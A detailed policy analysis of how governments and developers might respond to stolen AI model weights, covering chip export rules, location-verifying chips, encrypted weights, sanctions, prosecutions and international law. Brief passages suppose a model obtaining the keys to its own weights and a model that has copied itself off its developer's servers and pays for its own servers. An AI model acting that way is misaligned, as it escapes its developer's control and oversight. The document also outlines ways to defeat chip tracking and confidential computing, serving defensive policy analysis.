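This is a big change, but the rule still covers the delivery of chips, not remote access to them. A data centre that already has its chips may need nothing more from an American exporter for years. BIS could argue that the rule applies to such a data centre anyway, though a court might not agree. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, and taking on a Chinese customer might count as such a change.

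BIS has been reluctant to shut down chips that are already running. In guidance issued in May 2026, it reminded exporters that they need a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023, so some data centres had presumably received chips unlawfully. BIS (2026) nevertheless said that genuine operators did not have to stop using those chips. Switching off thousands of chips would have hurt many innocent customers, but the decision gives hosts that already have chips some reason to feel safe.

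The word "significant" leaves another gap. BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, which takes thousands of chips. The rule is unlikely to cover a customer who rents 32 chips to run a stolen model.

Controls on remote access would close these gaps. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS impose such controls, but it has not become law. The defence bill may have much the same effect. The former official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote said it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would help less if the department exempted small customers.

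The United States also has no general rule requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule.

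Some export licences impose narrower duties. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters of H200s must give BIS lists of the remote users they expect from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They must also check that the data centre limits transfers of model weights. That condition is unusual because it covers model weights as well as chips, but it applies only to licence applicants.

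### A shell company in Malaysia or the Gulf

Suppose a Chinese company has a stolen American model and doesn't want to run it in China, where the government might take it. It pays a local agent to set up a company in Kuala Lumpur. The new company says it makes customer-service software and rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs $17.5 million a year. The chips could run about 2,000 AI agents.

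The data centre bought its H100s in 2024, so the new licence rule for Malaysia did not apply to those chips. To buy more, it will have to tell its supplier whether it serves Chinese companies. It may honestly answer no, because its customer is Malaysian on paper.

| Who | What they might notice | What they could switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre | A young company with no real customers, and an upload of 1.5 terabytes | The servers, within minutes |
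| The shell company's bank | Rent money arriving from unrelated companies in China or Hong Kong | Its account |
| Nvidia or the server's seller | False or vague answers about customers | New deliveries and support |
| Malaysian officials | The agent's other companies, or a warning from abroad | The servers, by ordering the data centre to act |
| BIS | The same facts, if somebody reports them | Future exports to the data centre |
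| The model's developer | Familiar answers, if the company sells access to the public | Nothing directly |

The data centre operator has the best chance of noticing a stolen model, and is the only one on the list that can act at once. But the upload would look much like an honest start-up's, and the bank probably has more revealing information. In the August 2025 smuggling case, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China that were not the stated buyers.

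Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so it could not turn them off remotely. American officials cannot order a Malaysian company to turn off its chips, but they can threaten its supply of new ones. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It listed possible responses, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls for the whole country. Malaysia earns a lot from data centres, so it would have good reason to act on a credible warning.

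A Gulf data centre would be easier to influence. The largest operators there, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, have close ties to their governments and want far more American chips than they have. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each of them, with security and reporting conditions. An operator that expects to ask for another licence next year is unlikely to protect a customer worth $17.5 million, though it may take months to learn that the customer is running a stolen model.

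If the shell company rented from an American cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia, American prosecutors could go directly to the provider's head office. The November rule makes chips easier to get for American-owned data centres in Malaysia than for locally owned ones, so prosecutors will probably be able to reach a larger share of the market this way.

Whoever finds the copy, switching it off does not get rid of the model, because the Chinese company still has the file. With a ten-gigabit connection, the company could send a model of K3's size to another data centre in about 21 minutes, and it may well have a second account ready. It does lose the rent it has paid, the agents' unfinished work and its cover story. A thousand chips are also harder to replace at short notice than thirty-two.

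### Chips that report their location

Officials could enforce export controls more easily if they knew where the chips were. A chip can help prove its location by replying quickly to a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at most about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100*t* kilometres away.

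A server in Singapore can test a claim that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres away, by timing the chip's answer. If the answer arrives in six milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer, but that only makes the chip look further away than it is. Servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location.

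The secret key is the weak point, as Scher and Thiergart explain. Someone who extracts it could ship the chip to Shenzhen and use the key on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in its place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Officials would know it was missing but not where it went, which is still useful if a thousand chips from one buyer stop responding in the same week. Slow networks would cause some false alarms.

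The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it. Foster's account is believable because timing a signed message is not hard, but it is harder to protect the key from a state that owns the chip and has a good laboratory.

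The Chip Security Act, which is part of the defence bill, would require such a mechanism on exported chips, but it may not lead to location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms and up to a year to impose one. Periodic inspections of data centres would satisfy the requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that scheduled inspections give smugglers time to move equipment. The indicted Super Micro executive's alleged use of dummy servers suggests that evasion is a real problem even when auditors do look.

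The March version also applied only to chips exported after the requirement begins, so the millions already abroad might never carry a tracker. A location signal would not expose the shell company in Kuala Lumpur, because its chips are where they should be. Tracking would make smuggling harder, which mostly affects a host that wants to build a large data centre in a forbidden country.

A more ambitious design would check what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare what is in the chip's memory with the job its owner has declared. A host with such chips would have trouble loading a stolen model undetected. In 2024 they thought one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips, though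 a host would not fit it voluntarily.

### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer can also try to make the stolen file useless. The usual method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the owner of the machine cannot read. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate server.
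2. When a machine needs to run the model, its chips produce a signed statement of what they are and what software they are running. The manufacturer built the signing key into each chip.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the statement with a list of approved hardware and software.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key into the protected area, where the chips unlock the weights and use them.

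A thief who copies the model file from a disk gets only the encrypted version. A host in Pyongyang could not run the model even with the right kind of chip, because the key server would not approve its machine. A developer could add a location check, so that an approved chip stops getting keys if the check finds it in the wrong place.

Nvidia has sold chips with these features since the H100, but most companies do not use them to run models. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, say the features add delays of about 10 to 20 per cent. They also say the protection must cover every machine involved, so a single ordinary server breaks it. The weights also sit unencrypted in the chip's memory during use. The chip blocks other programs from reading them, but someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to get round that. The paper proposes scattering the weights around the memory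 so that a raw copy is difficult to reassemble. This is meant to make theft harder, and it offers no protection if the attacker controls the operating system.

Scher and Thiergart likewise doubted that existing chips would withstand a well-equipped state. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the most important work still to be done in AI security, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

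Even a perfect version would not stop everyone. A spy whose job is to approve machines could approve the wrong one. Researchers need to change the weights during training and fine-tuning, so the developer would have to protect the machines they use as strictly as the ones that serve customers. A model that helps run the company's security might find ways to get the keys to its own weights. If anyone got the decrypted weights out, the encryption would not protect that copy.

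Encrypting the model file is still the most promising technical measure against small hosts, because it works before the theft and doesn't depend on finding anyone afterwards. It might completely stop a group that needs only four servers and is therefore unaffected by trackers on chips.

### Controls against each of the host's aims

Export controls do very little to stop a host that wants to run only a few copies. Thirty-two chips are enough for such a host, and they cost $64 an hour to rent or about $900,000 to buy at the price in the Thai case. At that purchase price, the December 2025 case alone involved about 5,600 chips, which would have been enough for 175 such hosts.

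Mass use of a stolen model is much harder for everyone except China. The 25,000 chips needed for a national programme would cost about $700 million. Russia could perhaps smuggle in that many over several years, but Iran would struggle to. A cloud provider renting out that many chips would want to know a lot about the customer. China already has enough chips, so the controls mainly force it to choose between using them to run the stolen model and leaving them for companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to serve their own customers.

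How hard it is to prevent further training of a stolen model depends on how much computing the training needs. Fine-tuning on 64 chips for half a day is as hard to prevent as running a few copies. A full training run of 10^26 operations would take about a year on 5,000 Blackwell chips, roughly the number DeepSeek is said to have. Such a run also has to happen in a few large, well-connected data centres, where the November rule and the smuggling investigations are most likely to have an effect.

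If a host has to collect chips before it can run a stolen model, the delay may make the theft useless. Free models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so if a government needed a year to smuggle in 25,000 chips, it would probably be better off running a newly downloaded free model on them. A Chinese laboratory that already has the chips could start running the stolen model within days or weeks.

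## Sanctions, prosecutions and lawsuits

Export controls limit what a host can buy. Sanctions target its money and its business partners, while prosecutors can charge the people involved and developers can sue them. None of these measures deletes the stolen copy, so they help only if the host gives it up to escape the penalty or if the penalty deters other thieves.

### From evidence to frozen assets

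Blocking sanctions freeze a party's property and bar Americans from doing business with it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers them. If a hosting company in Dubai knowingly ran a stolen American model, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The FBI, an intelligence agency or OFAC's own investigators collect evidence, such as payment records and server logs, and OFAC's staff write it up.
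2. Government lawyers check that the company meets the criteria of a particular sanctions order, which takes much less proof than a trial.
3. OFAC publishes the company's name, aliases and addresses. It gives no warning, because the company would use the time to move its money.
4. Any American who holds the company's property has to freeze it and tell OFAC within ten business days. The freeze also covers any firm in which blocked parties own half or more.
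5. The company can ask OFAC to take it off the list, or sue in an American court.

The company still owns the frozen money but can't use it, sometimes for decades. It may also lose its bank in Dubai. Most international dollar payments pass through an American bank, which has to stop any that involve a listed company, and many foreign banks refuse listed customers anyway.

Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who have no connection with the United States. In December 2023, President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from American banking if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, although their government opposed the sanctions. The Treasury could threaten the Dubai company's bank and suppliers in the same way. The threat would work if they valued access to dollars more than the company's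 business.

### Which American laws fit a stolen model

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president freeze foreign property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Obama used it in April 2015 to issue Executive Order 13694, which covers serious cyberattacks. His successors have amended the order several times. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), in force since January 2023, covers trade secrets stolen by any means.

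| Authority | What officials have to establish | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | A foreign threat grave enough for a declared emergency | More than 70 emergencies since 1977 |
| Order 13694 | A significant cyber threat from abroad, and the party's part in it | Well over a hundred people and organisations since 2016 |
| PAIPA | The party knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets | Two rounds in 2026, with eight names |

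A leading model's weights should count as a trade secret, because they are valuable, few people have them, and the developer tries to keep them secret. Order 13694 is well suited to a host that had no part in the break-in. One of its criteria covers foreign companies that receive or use trade secrets they know were stolen by hacking. Another covers anyone who gives the thieves material support, which could include a cloud provider that keeps them as a customer after a warning.

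The order is harder to apply when an employee steals a model on a drive, since officials must show that the theft involved hacking or something similar. PAIPA has no such requirement. Once the president identifies a company under PAIPA, he must impose at least five measures from a list of twelve, unless he waives them in the national interest. But he decides whom to identify, and no president identified anyone in the law's first three years.

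The first use of PAIPA, in February 2026, is the closest precedent for a stolen model. Peter Williams, an Australian, had pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools from an American company and selling them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, according to IANS's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker in cyber theft case* (2026). The State Department used PAIPA to sanction Sergey Zelenyuk, the broker's owner, along with his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). The Treasury listed them under order 13694 on the same day. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* adds that the broker had allegedly resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

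These tools, like model weights, were secret files that someone could copy in minutes. US authorities caught the insider but couldn't reach the buyer, so they sanctioned him, and they did not recover the files.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has had its own cyber sanctions since leaving the EU. To sanction someone, ministers need reasonable grounds to suspect that the person took part in harmful cyber activity, which can include damaging a company's commercial interests. Harm to another country also counts, so Britain could freeze the assets of someone who stole an American model.

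The EU created its cyber sanctions in 2019 and first used them in July 2020, when the targets included two Chinese hackers accused of stealing business secrets from companies on several continents. It can also impose sanctions over attacks on countries outside the EU, but all 27 member governments have to agree, and by mid-2025 they had listed only 17 people and four organisations. Neither Britain nor the EU has a close equivalent of PAIPA, so both would find it harder to sanction whoever benefits from an insider's theft.

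### What sanctioned hosting companies did next

Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. The United States and its allies sanctioned three Russian ones in 2025, which provides some evidence of how such hosts react to sanctions.

In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which had rented servers to users of LockBit's ransomware. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The raid probably did more immediate damage than the sanctions, but police could carry it out only because Zservers kept machines in a country whose police wanted to help.

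The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, in July. Within weeks, Aeza began moving its internet addresses to a British company called Hypercore. In response, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November. The US Treasury also sanctioned companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping Aeza evade the earlier sanctions.

The allies sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg company that had served LockBit, on the same day as Hypercore. Nobody has publicly shown how much business Media Land lost as a result. Its owner had sold hosting on criminal forums for years under the name Yalishanda. Russia tolerates such companies much as it tolerates ransomware gangs.

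In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company run by two Moldovan brothers, with similar results. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that Stark had started rearranging its assets before the sanctions took effect. It carried on under a new brand, with a Dutch company behind it.

A host running a stolen model could change its name just as easily, and it needs only one customer, whereas Aeza had to advertise. But Aeza could rent ordinary servers almost anywhere. A host that needs 32 AI chips has far fewer suppliers to choose from, and they will ask a newly registered company more questions. Repeated sanctions listings could therefore hurt such a host more than they hurt Aeza, provided that somebody can find it each time.

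### Tornado Cash and a model that nobody controls

Sanctions need a target, and a leaked model on a file-sharing network may not have one. Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, raised a similar problem. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main programs. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million.

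Six users sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that OFAC had exceeded its powers, by reasoning that went roughly like this:

1. IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest.
2. Something is property only if somebody can own it, which includes being able to keep others from using it.
3. Nobody can change these programs or keep anyone from using them.
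4. Therefore they are not property, and OFAC cannot block them.

The judges accepted that criminals' use of the mixer was a real problem, but said Congress would have to update the law. The programs kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025.

OFAC probably could not block the leaked model file itself either, though for a slightly different reason than with Tornado Cash. The claim that the weights are nobody's property is weaker here, because an American developer arguably still owns something in them. But IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and an American company's ownership is not a foreign interest. An Iranian who downloads the file may have an interest in his own copy, but blocking that copy would achieve nothing.

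The comparison with Tornado Cash is weaker once somebody runs the model. Thousands of computers around the world run Ethereum's programs automatically, but a set of weights does nothing until someone supplies chips and electricity. Whoever supplies them can be a target even if the file can't. The ruling therefore protects a leaked model much less than it protected Tornado Cash, at least while running the model takes a rack of expensive chips.

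The law would be harder to apply to a model that had copied itself off its developer's servers and was paying for its own. OFAC lists people and organisations, and a model is neither. OFAC could list the companies renting servers to the model. It could also ask the issuers of dollar-backed cryptocurrencies to freeze the model's coins, as they already do with some criminals' coins, but Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. The appeals court's decision binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so judges elsewhere might rule differently.

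### A state that is already cut off

Sanctioning North Korea for running a stolen model would change little there, because the United States has little left to sanction. It has blocked all North Korean government property within its reach since 2016, and it listed the country's best-known hacking group, Lazarus, in 2019. North Korean hackers still stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to an estimate by the blockchain company Chainalysis.

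North Korea's foreign helpers have more to lose than it does. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks for over a year in response, and got the money back in 2007 as part of a deal.

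Cryptocurrency has since made North Korea less dependent on banks like that one. But if North Korea ran a stolen model on rented chips, somebody would have to sign a contract with a data centre and convert cryptocurrency to pay the rent. Those intermediaries are the useful targets, but there would be no equivalent targets if the chips were already in Pyongyang.

### Six companies named for distillation

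China's AI companies have far more to lose than North Korea does. Whether the American government would act against them depends largely on politics, and the dispute over distillation gives some evidence on that.

American companies complained early in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were training their own models on answers from American ones. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House promised in April to respond, but Lawfare doubted that the plan would deter the laboratories. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that if the activity became theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that China would defend its interests if the United States harmed them, according to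 ICT Business' *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory listed which American models each company had targeted, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

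CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations about distillation a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and that China's foreign ministry said they were unfounded. CNN had asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment.

Three months later, nobody appears to have received a penalty for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. The measures that followed had other stated reasons.

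| Date in 2026 | American measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | PAIPA sanctions on five Chinese entities | An engineer's theft of documents from Google |
| 19 November | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Remote access to advanced chips |
| 23 November | Entity List entries for Megaspeed and six others | Risk of diverting chips |

One of the six others was Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. The official notice cites only a risk of chip diversion, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Officials may have chosen Apex partly because of the distillation dispute, but nothing they have published shows this.

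The American companies' own defences seem to have had more effect than the threats. Zhou describes new safeguards at Anthropic, including one that stops users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model partly because of such safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These safeguards would not work on a stolen copy of a model.

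The response to a theft of weights might well be tougher. Hacking into a company and copying its model is clearly theft, while lawyers can argue about whether distillation is, because it breaks a company's terms of use but is a common technique. Penalties for distillation may also still come, since sanctions tend to be slow. The October sanctions came nine months after the engineer's conviction. On the other hand, the agencies had better evidence against these six companies than they would probably have against a secret host, and a cabinet member was promising to act at the time.

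### The Economic Espionage Act

Prosecutors would probably charge the thief under both the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and ordinary anti-hacking law. The Act has two main offences. Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would hurt the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew the theft would do so. Both offences also cover anyone who receives or possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen, so an executive who knowingly accepts stolen weights could face charges without accessing the developer's computers.

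The Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. A hacker in Shanghai who copies a file from a server in Oregon presumably meets that second condition, but bringing him to trial is harder. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage in 2014 and has never tried any of them.

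Suspects who travel abroad are at greater risk of arrest. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018 after he came to meet a GE Aviation engineer who was secretly helping the FBI. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but he returned to China two years later in a prisoner exchange.

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models but, as far as the published accounts show, did not include a model's weights. Ding was meanwhile discussing a senior job with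 one Chinese start-up and founding another, Zhisuan.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied to a Shanghai government talent programme and written about helping China catch up in computing power, but he did so in late 2023, months after the uploads. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

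Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding got one year minus a day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts.

Prosecutors in a weights case could avoid the problem by charging only theft, which doesn't require a link to a foreign government. Ding's sentence may also be a poor guide to the sentence in such a case, since a working copy of an unreleased model would be worth much more than his files. Still, someone deciding whether to copy the weights for a few million dollars will notice that Ding got less than a year in prison.

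The State Department then used PAIPA to go further than the court had. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five measures against each of the funds, including an asset freeze, limits on large American bank loans and a ban on significant American investment. The freeze already stops nearly everything the other four cover, so officials seem to have picked those four largely to reach the minimum of five.

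MiraclePlus has many other investments, so it has much more to lose than Zhisuan. If investors come to believe that one founder with stolen files can get a whole fund frozen, they may check more carefully where a startup's model came from. That could deter some commercial hosts, though it would not affect a state laboratory funded by the government.

### What the developer can get from a court

The developer can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can ask an American court to prohibit use of the stolen model and to award damages, which the judge can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, the court can send marshals to seize the file before the defendant knows about the suit. The developer has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

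Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, shows how far abroad an American lawsuit can reach. Hytera had hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of files with them. In 2024 an appeals court in Chicago allowed Motorola to recover Hytera's profits from worldwide sales, about $407 million, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. Motorola had leverage because Hytera sold radios in America and wanted to keep doing so. A company that used a stolen model only inside China could ignore a similar judgment.

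Developers can also sue people whose names they don't yet know. In December 2024 Microsoft sued an unidentified group that was using stolen customer passwords to make Microsoft's AI services produce forbidden images. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and two months later Microsoft named four of the people involved, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Lawsuits like this are useful mainly for getting records from American companies and taking down whatever the defendants keep on American servers.

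The Dutch data-centre company from the earlier examples would be an easier target. EU law lets a developer seek a court order against anyone who uses a trade secret when they knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it unlawfully. A letter from the developer's lawyers with decent evidence would be enough to show that the company knew or should have known. The company would probably then stop serving the customer.

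Courts can do less after a public leak. When LLaMA's weights spread in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that helped people download them. GitHub removed the program, but the weights kept circulating on the file-sharing network. It is also unclear whether American copyright covers weights, since a training process, not a person, produces the numbers. Weights that anyone can download eventually stop being a trade secret. The developer could then still sue the leaker, but probably not people who innocently picked up the file later.

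### Why governments may hold back, and why penalties may fail

Officials can impose sanctions even when they aren't sure who has the model, but a mistake can be embarrassing. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the evidence was thin, and the Pentagon dropped the listing. A government that can show allies that two sets of weights match has a much stronger case than the Pentagon had against Xiaomi.

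Many hosts, such as hacking units, also have no assets in America to freeze. Commercial laboratories are more exposed because they have investors, foreign customers and staff who want to travel abroad. Alibaba's shares, for example, trade in New York. If the American government is willing to use sanctions, they are a serious threat to the companies that could make the most commercial use of a stolen model.

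Washington's willingness to impose sanctions depends partly on how China would respond. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which mainly restricts their business with the American military. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains the effects. Two weeks later China banned exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American companies. They included drone makers and firms involved in mining rare earths, according to Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports to American* (2026). Freezing all of Alibaba's assets would harm the company far more than the Pentagon's listing, and Washington would have to expect stronger retaliation.

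After the October sanctions on the companies connected to Ding, Beijing promised "necessary measures" without naming any, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported the next day. So the United States can probably punish a start-up and its investors without much retaliation, but not one of the large companies that have enough chips to run a stolen model on a national scale.

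Trade talks make this worse. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone networks, to protect a trade truce. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* describes similar restraint over DeepSeek. The distillation advisory came out in the same month President Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington. Holding sanctions back sometimes gets a government something in exchange, but a Chinese official who has seen several threats go unfulfilled may conclude that a stolen model would become one more item in the negotiations.

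Since 1988, IEEPA has also barred the president from using it to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Congress later extended this exemption to any format. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech relied on the exemption in its suit over the June order, since dropped, arguing that Anthropic's models and their answers are protected information.

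The argument that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers model weights has some basis, since a file of weights is information in the everyday sense. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because people use the app to exchange films, pictures and other protected material. OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist when the transaction takes place. On that reading, a finished set of weights might be exempt, but a model's answers are not, because the model produces them on demand. Congress also excluded from the exemption some exports that the government controls for national security, so the export-control entry for weights that BIS deleted in November would have helped the Treasury.

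The exemption would not stop OFAC from freezing a host's bank account or barring Americans from selling it chips, since neither money nor chips are information. It would matter most if OFAC tried to stop Americans from downloading a stolen model that a sanctioned company had published. Congress could close the gap with a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law.

A host that wants to comply may still be unable to get sanctions lifted. Governments normally lift them when the target changes its behaviour and outsiders can verify the change. Libya let American and British officials fly its centrifuge parts out of the country in January 2004, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. But a host can never prove that it has deleted its last copy of a model, so if the United States demands that proof, the host has less reason to comply. The United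 States would do better to demand things it can observe, such as closing a commercial service built on the model or dismissing the people who arranged the theft.

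## What other states may do against a host state

Sanctions and lawsuits put pressure on people and companies. If a host state runs the stolen model itself, or protects whoever does, the victim's government has to deal with that state directly. International law allows some responses at any time, and others only if the host state has broken that law first.

| Response | Legal test | Applied to a stolen model |
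|---|---|---|
| Request for help | None, though a treaty may oblige the host state to cooperate | Useful mainly where the host is unwitting |
| Protest, or another unfriendly but lawful act | None | Always available |
| Countermeasure | The host state has breached a duty it owes the victim state | Depends on whether the theft or the hosting was a breach |
| Cyber operation against the copy | Disputed, because states disagree about when hacking breaks the law | Lawful on some views, and on others only as a countermeasure |
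| Armed force in self-defence | An armed attack, or for many states an imminent one | Theft and hosting do not meet it |

Asking the host state for help takes little effort. The United States and the Netherlands both belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, so American officials can ask Dutch officials to preserve a server's data quickly, before the paperwork for seizing it is done. China and Russia have not joined the convention. Even a refused request is useful, because the host state can no longer claim it didn't know about the stolen model.

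Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act "retorsion". In December 2016, for example, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials over the hacking of that year's election. It did not have to show that Russia had broken international law, because any state may send foreign diplomats home.

### Whether hosting breaks international law

The International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, on mines in Albanian waters, is the main authority on what a state owes its neighbours. The court held that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Albania was responsible because it had failed to warn ships about the mines, regardless of who had laid them. This duty, known as due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm it knows about, but those steps do not have to succeed.

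Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat it as binding law. Britain and Israel have said it is not a binding rule because too few states act as if they were bound by it. The sceptics have a fair point that governments would have little reason to call something voluntary if they already had to do it. But the International Court of Justice stated the duty as a general principle in 1949, and nobody has explained very well why computers should be an exception.

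Even if the duty is binding, a government that lets a group keep a stolen model has probably not breached it yet:

1. The duty concerns acts that violate the rights of other states.
2. A group that quietly runs the model violates the developer's rights, and the developer is a company.
3. The host state therefore breaches the duty only once it knowingly lets the group use the model against another state.

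The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law by a group of experts, also requires that the harm to the other state be serious. If a gang in Russia used a stolen model to shut down German hospitals, Russia would have to take reasonable steps to stop the attacks once it knew about them. Until then, Germany could object to the model but would have difficulty identifying a rule that Russia had broken.

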